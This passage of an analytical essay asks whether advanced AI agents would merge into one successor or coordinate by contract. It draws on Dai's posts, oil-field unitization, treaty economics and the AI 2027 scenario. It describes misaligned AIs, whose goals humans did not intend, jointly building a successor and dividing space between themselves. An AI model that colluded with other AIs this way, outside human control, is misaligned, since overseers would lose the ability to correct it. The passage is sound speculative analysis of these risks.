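In 1937 Coase asked why firms exist when people could trade with one another. His answer was that trading has costs, so a firm grows until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result from someone else. Dai made the same kind of comparison for AIs in the 2008 message. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, because managers and employees have aims of their own. A merged AI wouldn't have this problem, since it would pursue only the agreed goal. The original AIs would need to check it only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

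A single check can be worth a lot to a patient agent. If an agreement takes 1 unit of resources a year to uphold, that is equivalent to giving up 20 units today for an agent that discounts the future at 5% a year, but 1,000 units for one that discounts it at 0.1%.

But the same skill would also make contracts easier to enforce. If two agents can build a successor and be sure it will pursue an agreed goal, they can also build an inspector and be sure it will report violations honestly. In the message, Dai also recognized a limit for minds that rewrite themselves instead of merging. Once only two groups remained, no third party would be left to enforce the change.

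Dai made another argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Many industries favor large companies, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which eventually stops companies from growing. If all of a company's workers were AIs that shared its chief executive's aims, nearly all the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Dai suggested that a country might put its whole productive economy under one such AI and outcompete countries that didn't.

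One of Dai's examples was monopolies that charge each other too much. Suppose one company makes chips and another uses them to sell computing power. Each is a monopoly, the only cost either has is what the second pays for chips, and customers buy 12 − *P* units at a price of *P*. The chip maker will charge 6 per unit and the computing company will charge 9, so they will sell 3 units, earning the chip maker 18 and the computing company 9. If they merged, they would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36. But they could also earn 36 in total without merging if the chip maker agreed to charge a fixed fee of between 18 and 27 and nothing per unit. The difficulty would be agreeing on the fee, especially if only one company knew how much customers would buy.

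Dai's argument is a good reason to expect that one agent could run a very large territory efficiently, and so that *m*, the cost of merging, is lower. It doesn't show that two agents that are already large and want different things would gain much by merging.

### What an agreement would have to check

Agreements face different obstacles depending on which gain they are meant to capture.

| Gain | What the agents must be able to check | Who has to take part |
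|---|---|---|
| Ending a race | Who ends up holding what | Nearly everyone who can reach the same targets |
| Pooling matter | What each agent puts in and takes out | Only the agents that pool |
| Pooling research | Whether anyone is hiding results | Only the agents that share |
| Delaying irreversible steps | Launches, new successors, dangerous experiments | Everyone able to take the step |
| Supplying public goods | Whether each agent pays | Enough of those who benefit to cover the cost |

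The gains from pooling matter look easiest to capture by agreement, because matter is hard to fake and outsiders don't have to join. The gains from sharing research are harder to capture, because an agent can't easily prove that it has no secret discoveries. It could share a laboratory with its rivals but might still hold back its best ideas.

Agents could end a race by fixing their shares in advance, as with the disputed star system. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* discusses an arrangement in which a treaty-enforcing AI limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute. Nobody would have to measure how much fuel each side burned, but someone would have to stop any agent that took more than its share.

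Strong defenses could make that difficult. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how rival powers might keep a deal to share resources with no government above them. They could grow at the same pace and punish small violations before these added up. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The essay notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less reason to break the peace.

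If defense dominates, agents can't punish a violator by attacking it. They could still refuse to trade with it or keep a deposit it had paid, but these penalties might not deter an agent that stood to gain a thousand stars. Defense dominance could therefore weaken agreements, which would be a reason to merge apart from avoiding war. But it also makes a violation less likely to threaten what the others already own, so they have less to fear from trusting each other.

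Governments already face a version of the problem of irreversible steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would forbid its members to develop superintelligent AI and would limit the computation used in training. Members wouldn't have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to support reasonable measures to do so, or at least not obstruct them. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

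Rodriguez and Cox describe how that plan would work without a single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other countries. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. Even so, the plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%. If these estimates are right, getting everyone to agree would be harder than checking data centers.

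### How oil companies failed to agree

Oil companies have long tried to use contracts to end the race to pump oil from shared fields. A single oil field often lies under land with many owners. In the United States, the rule of capture gives the oil to whoever pumps it out, and oil flows underground from one lease to the next, so each company drills quickly to take its neighbors' oil before they take its own. Even without attacking each other's property, the companies pay for far more wells than they need, and pumping too fast lowers the pressure underground, which traps much of the oil for good.

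The owners can end the race by unitizing the field, which means one company operates all of it and the others each receive an agreed share of the net revenue. This is close to a merger for that field, since the owners hand control to a single operator and permanently fix their weights.

*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) gathers estimates of the gains. A trade journal estimated that early unitization would increase the oil recovered from one common type of field by two to five times. In another estimate, companies recovered 44% of the oil in fully unitized fields and 39% in partly unitized ones. Companies at the Slaughter field in west Texas failed to agree on a single unit and formed 28 smaller ones. They then drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing, at a cost of about $156 million.

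Although owners had much to gain from agreeing, Wiggins and Libecap (1985) found in *Oil field unitization* that private negotiations generally failed. The table shows the share of oil that came from fully unitized fields in three states with different rules.

| State | Rule | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Mostly federal land, where companies usually agree before drilling | 58% | 82% |
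| Oklahoma | A large enough majority can force the rest to join | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | Every owner must agree | 0% | 20% |

Texas antitrust law had effectively banned these agreements until 1949, which helps explain the zero. But a large gap remained in 1975. Libecap and Wiggins estimated that, after allowing for field size and depletion, federal rules raised the unitized share that year by 59 percentage points compared with Texas, and Oklahoma's rules raised it by 14.

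The main obstacle was private information. Each company learned about the field from its own wells, and its engineers interpreted the results in their own way. At the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

A simple example shows how this blocks a deal. Suppose a field yields 100 under one operator and 70 under competition, and has five leases that look equally good. One lease's owner knows from its own records that it would get 30% of the competitive output, or 21. An equal share of the unitized field is worth only 20, so it refuses. The others could give it 25 and still gain, but if they took its word, every other owner would claim to have a rich lease too.

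Small companies with one very productive lease were the most likely to hold out. Large companies usually owned several leases in a field, so a good deal on one could make up for a bad deal on another. State regulators had also let small companies drill more wells per acre, an advantage they would have lost by joining. In Texas, small companies repeatedly blocked compulsory unitization laws. Weaver (1986) reports that by 1985 Texas was the only producing state without such a law, though a substantial amount of unitization had still taken place there.

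Compulsion made a difference in Oklahoma, where 134 of 261 sampled fields went ahead with less than unanimous agreement. But the federal approach worked best. Companies on federal land usually formed a unit before anyone had found oil, when they all knew equally little, and divided the proceeds by acreage. On older federal fields, where drilling had come first, negotiations broke down much as they did in Texas. This suggests the timing mattered more than who owned the land.

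### Would the same obstacle block a merger?

Merging agents would probably struggle to agree on terms even if they could enforce them. American courts could enforce the oil companies' contracts, but the companies often still couldn't agree on shares. Merging agents would have to agree on how much weight each would get, and each would know more than the others about its own technology, plans and prospects. Each would also have much more at stake than an oil company, which risked only its share of one field. Companies that did agree almost never revised their shares later, because once the operator had rearranged the wells, nobody could tell which lease the oil would have come from. Merged agents would have the same problem, because nobody could tell what each would have achieved alone.

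Advanced AIs might get around the problem by letting a program they both trusted examine their records and report only the facts needed to set the weights. That would also help them write contracts, so private information isn't a clear reason to prefer either merging or contracts. A limited contract does give the parties less to argue about, though. For example, two agents can agree on a boundary between two star systems without agreeing on the value of everything they own.

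Merging has an advantage once the agents have agreed. Mohan and Goorha (2011) argued in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* that unitization can sometimes do worse than competition because the contracts can't cover everything. They linked this failure to the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource is underused because several owners can each block its use. A merged agent with one set of goals has no separate owners to block it.

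### Treaties achieve least when most is at stake

Agents with no court to enforce their agreements need ones that every member would rather keep than break. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concluded that such treaties can achieve little more than countries would without them. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) adds that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to at least 200. But all the world's countries can sustain a treaty only when the gains from cooperating are small.

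A simplified version shows why. Suppose each of 100 agents can pay 1 for protection that is worth *b* to every agent, including itself. If *b* is less than 1, no agent will pay alone. A group of *k* members gains by paying together if *kb* is more than 1. If the group is larger than necessary, a member can leave while the rest still find it worth paying, which saves that member 1 and loses it only *b*. Members stop leaving only when one more departure would make the rest stop paying.

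| Worth of each payment to every agent (*b*) | Total gain if all 100 pay | Members of a stable treaty | Gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,900 | 4 | 116 |
| 0.0105 | 5 | 96 | 4.8 |

The treaty captures 96% of the gain when the gain is small but only 4% when it is large, because a few members can then achieve something worthwhile by themselves and everyone else can safely stay out.

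Merging prevents members from leaving, but an agent can still refuse to join while benefiting from what the others contribute, as in the earlier example of ten agents. To prevent this, the agents would need to make the offer all or nothing, so that nobody contributes unless everyone does. In the first row of the table, each agent would then gain 29 if they all agreed and nothing if any one refused. This would work for a treaty as well as for a merger, provided the agents would give up the gains after a refusal. So in this model the ability to commit matters most, and merging is just one thing agents could commit to.

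### Is law enough?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that AIs will suddenly start to act as one. Barnett thinks the ability to coordinate improves gradually. Current AIs can't merge, and by the time humans hand over control of the world, Barnett expects that AIs will probably coordinate only modestly better than people do. If power became concentrated in a group of cooperating AIs, people would, in this view, have time to notice and respond. Barnett also expects law, compromise and trade to hold up well among agents with different goals and unequal power, because working within a legal system usually wastes less than fighting. Some AIs might coordinate unusually well without making that system collapse.

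Critics replied that gradual improvement could still end with AIs that act like a single agent, and that today's poor coordination is little evidence about later systems. Barnett's argument is mostly about the period when humans hand over control, so even if it is right about that period, it leaves open what mature agents would do.

Law may also fail to prevent waste. The rule of capture allowed oil companies to drain each other's fields, and the companies that benefited from it in Texas helped keep it in force. A legal system that protects each agent's property would stop theft between advanced agents, but if it gave unclaimed stars to whoever arrived first, it would encourage the race to claim them. To end the race, the agents would need a different rule, and some of them might do better under the first-come rule. A locust-like agent that doesn't mind the waste might never consent to the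 change.

Gradual improvement seems likely to help contracts before mergers, because agents that can barely trust each other can still make a small deal and extend it if it works. A full merger requires a lot of trust from the start. Forethought suggests that powers might merge some functions and keep the rest separate, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency.

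### An AI that only enforces a treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, includes both a merger and a halfway arrangement. In one ending, an American AI and a Chinese AI have each developed goals that humans didn't intend. They arrange for a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both and pursue a compromise between those goals. In the other ending, Consensus-1's overriding aim is to enforce a treaty that gives the American AI rights to most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI rights to the rest. Each side can use its share as it likes.

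The story also describes how two sides that don't trust each other could put such an AI in place. They gradually replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side broke the deal with 30% of the chips replaced, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival had. Neither side has to find every hidden data center beforehand, because Consensus-1 can hunt down the rest once it runs on most of the chips.

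An enforcer of this kind partly answers the worry about strong defenses, because it is already inside a violator's territory and doesn't have to break in. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes something similar on a smaller scale, with AI agents that follow their owners' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Space probes with shared prohibitions built in would work the same way, carrying the treaty to every colony, however distant.

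The appendix to *AI 2027* argues that anyone able to make a superintelligence follow a specification could also make it follow a treaty. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody can do this yet. But agents would need much the same technology to build a reliable merged successor, which weakens the case for merging. A superintelligence built to enforce a treaty could hold agents to fixed shares of space, ban known dangers and collect payments for public goods. Ordinary agreements have the most trouble binding everyone in these areas.

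The enforcer has more difficulty with situations the treaty doesn't cover. Suppose a colony finds a new experiment that would benefit A slightly but carries a small risk to B. A merged agent would use its weights to compare the benefit with the risk, but an enforcer would have no rule to apply. A and B could tell it to do whatever is best for both in such cases, but they would then have to agree on how it should weigh their goals, which is what they would have to bargain over in a merger. Giving the enforcer more discretion therefore makes it more like a merged agent.

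### Deciding early or deciding wisely

The weights are easier to settle before anyone knows who is ahead. Companies on federal land had the same advantage when they agreed before drilling. In Forethought's example, two powers each have a 50% chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. If they care about the order of magnitude of what they get, the gamble is worth as much to each as 100 units for certain, while an even split would give each 5,000. But once one side thinks it has more than about a 92% chance of winning, it will refuse an even split. The two might still agree on a smaller share for the weaker side, but they would have less to gain by then.

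But agents that decide early may not yet know what they want. Forethought warns that people might sign away resources and later realize they had reasoned poorly. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost at once for very little.

Contracts can allow for this. The parties could commit only a tenth of their future resources, for example, or let a wiser AI cancel the deal later if it was clearly a mistake when they made it. They could also set a date for review, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did by allowing one after 30 years, but they may then race for a better bargaining position as the date approaches.

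A merger is harder to renegotiate, because the original agents no longer have any leverage to insist on new terms. They could tell the merged agent to pursue whatever each of them would want after long reflection. But B would then accept goals that neither side could predict, and they would need to agree on how the merged agent should work those goals out. Agents that aren't racing would lose very little by waiting, so even a small chance of choosing the wrong goals is a good reason to put off merging. They could sign a temporary boundary agreement in the meantime.

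### Different goals under one authority

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore studied a similar trade-off in the size of nations. A larger nation can spread the cost of government over more people, but its policies suit the average person less well. Suppose people's preferences lie evenly along a line of length 1. Each nation covers a stretch of length *s*, pays *k* for a government and chooses the policy in the middle. If a person loses *a* for each unit of distance from that policy, the average cost per person is

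$$\frac{k}{s} + \frac{as}{4}$$

which is lowest when *s* = 2√(*k*/*a*). With *k* = 0.01 and *a* = 1, the best arrangement is five nations, at an average cost of 0.10. A single nation would cost 0.26 per person. If government cost 25 times as much, one nation would be best.

Differences in goals should burden a merged AI less than a nation. A nation usually applies the same laws to everyone, but a merged agent can build computers on one planet to satisfy one side's goals and leave another planet wild to satisfy the other's. Compromise hurts only when a decision affects both sides, as when one wants to fill empty worlds with life and the other wants to prevent it. Even then, the two would also affect each other if they stayed separate.

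### One point of failure

Bostrom warned in a 2005 note that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. When a single state stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and it can adopt ideas that worked elsewhere. A singleton lacks these corrections because it has no neighbors. Separate agents with strong defenses would not be able to invade each other, but they could still learn from each other's successes and mistakes.

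Suppose ten separate agents each have a 1% chance of developing a fault that ruins its work, and a merged agent has the same 1% chance. For goals that only one agent cares about, the risk is 1% either way. For a goal they all share, the separate agents have about a 10% chance of losing some of the work, usually a tenth of it, while the merged agent has a 1% chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is 1% in both cases, but agents that especially fear total failure would rather stay separate. If separate agents could repair half of one another's faults, their expected loss would fall to 0.5%.

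A merged agent could reduce its risk by checking itself more thoroughly than any of the ten had the resources to, and by keeping independent divisions, which would also protect the variety of its research. Bostrom likewise suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within it. But whatever holds those divisions together could still fail. Merging attracted Dai because the original agents would need to check their successor only once, but if they miss a flaw, they will no longer exist to fix it.

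### A merged agent that isn't a standard maximizer

The merged agent described so far is an ordinary expected utility maximizer whose goal is a weighted sum of the original agents' goals. Two months after proposing this design, Dai (2008) found in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that rational agents would sometimes refuse to create such a successor.

One reason is that they may have different beliefs. In Dai's example, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which each AI could instead spend on something it values at 2. Each values the contents of the safe at 3. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stay separate, each will try its own combination, for an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. Trying one would then be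 worth only 1.35, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, and both refuse to merge because each thinks the other is wrong about the combination.

Goals can cause the same trouble. Dai imagined two AIs that each get a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes what they want, and 0 otherwise. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. They can't both succeed, and a war or an even split would leave both with nothing. Suppose a merged agent that gave both goals equal weight could succeed with paperclips 99% of the time and with staples 98% of the time. It would always choose paperclips, so the AI that wants staples wouldn't agree to merge. Different weights wouldn't help much. The AIs could choose weights that left the merged agent exactly indifferent, but the slightest change in the odds would then commit it entirely to one goal.

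Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss between the two goals, which would give each about a 49% chance of success. But a standard maximizer never values a gamble more than its best possible result, so it has no reason to toss the coin instead of choosing paperclips. Dai concluded that the standard account of rationality suits individuals better than agents that represent groups. The two AIs could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximizer with the winner's goal. This works only if the loser cannot back out after the toss, so they would first need the kind of enforceable contract they had hoped to avoid by merging.
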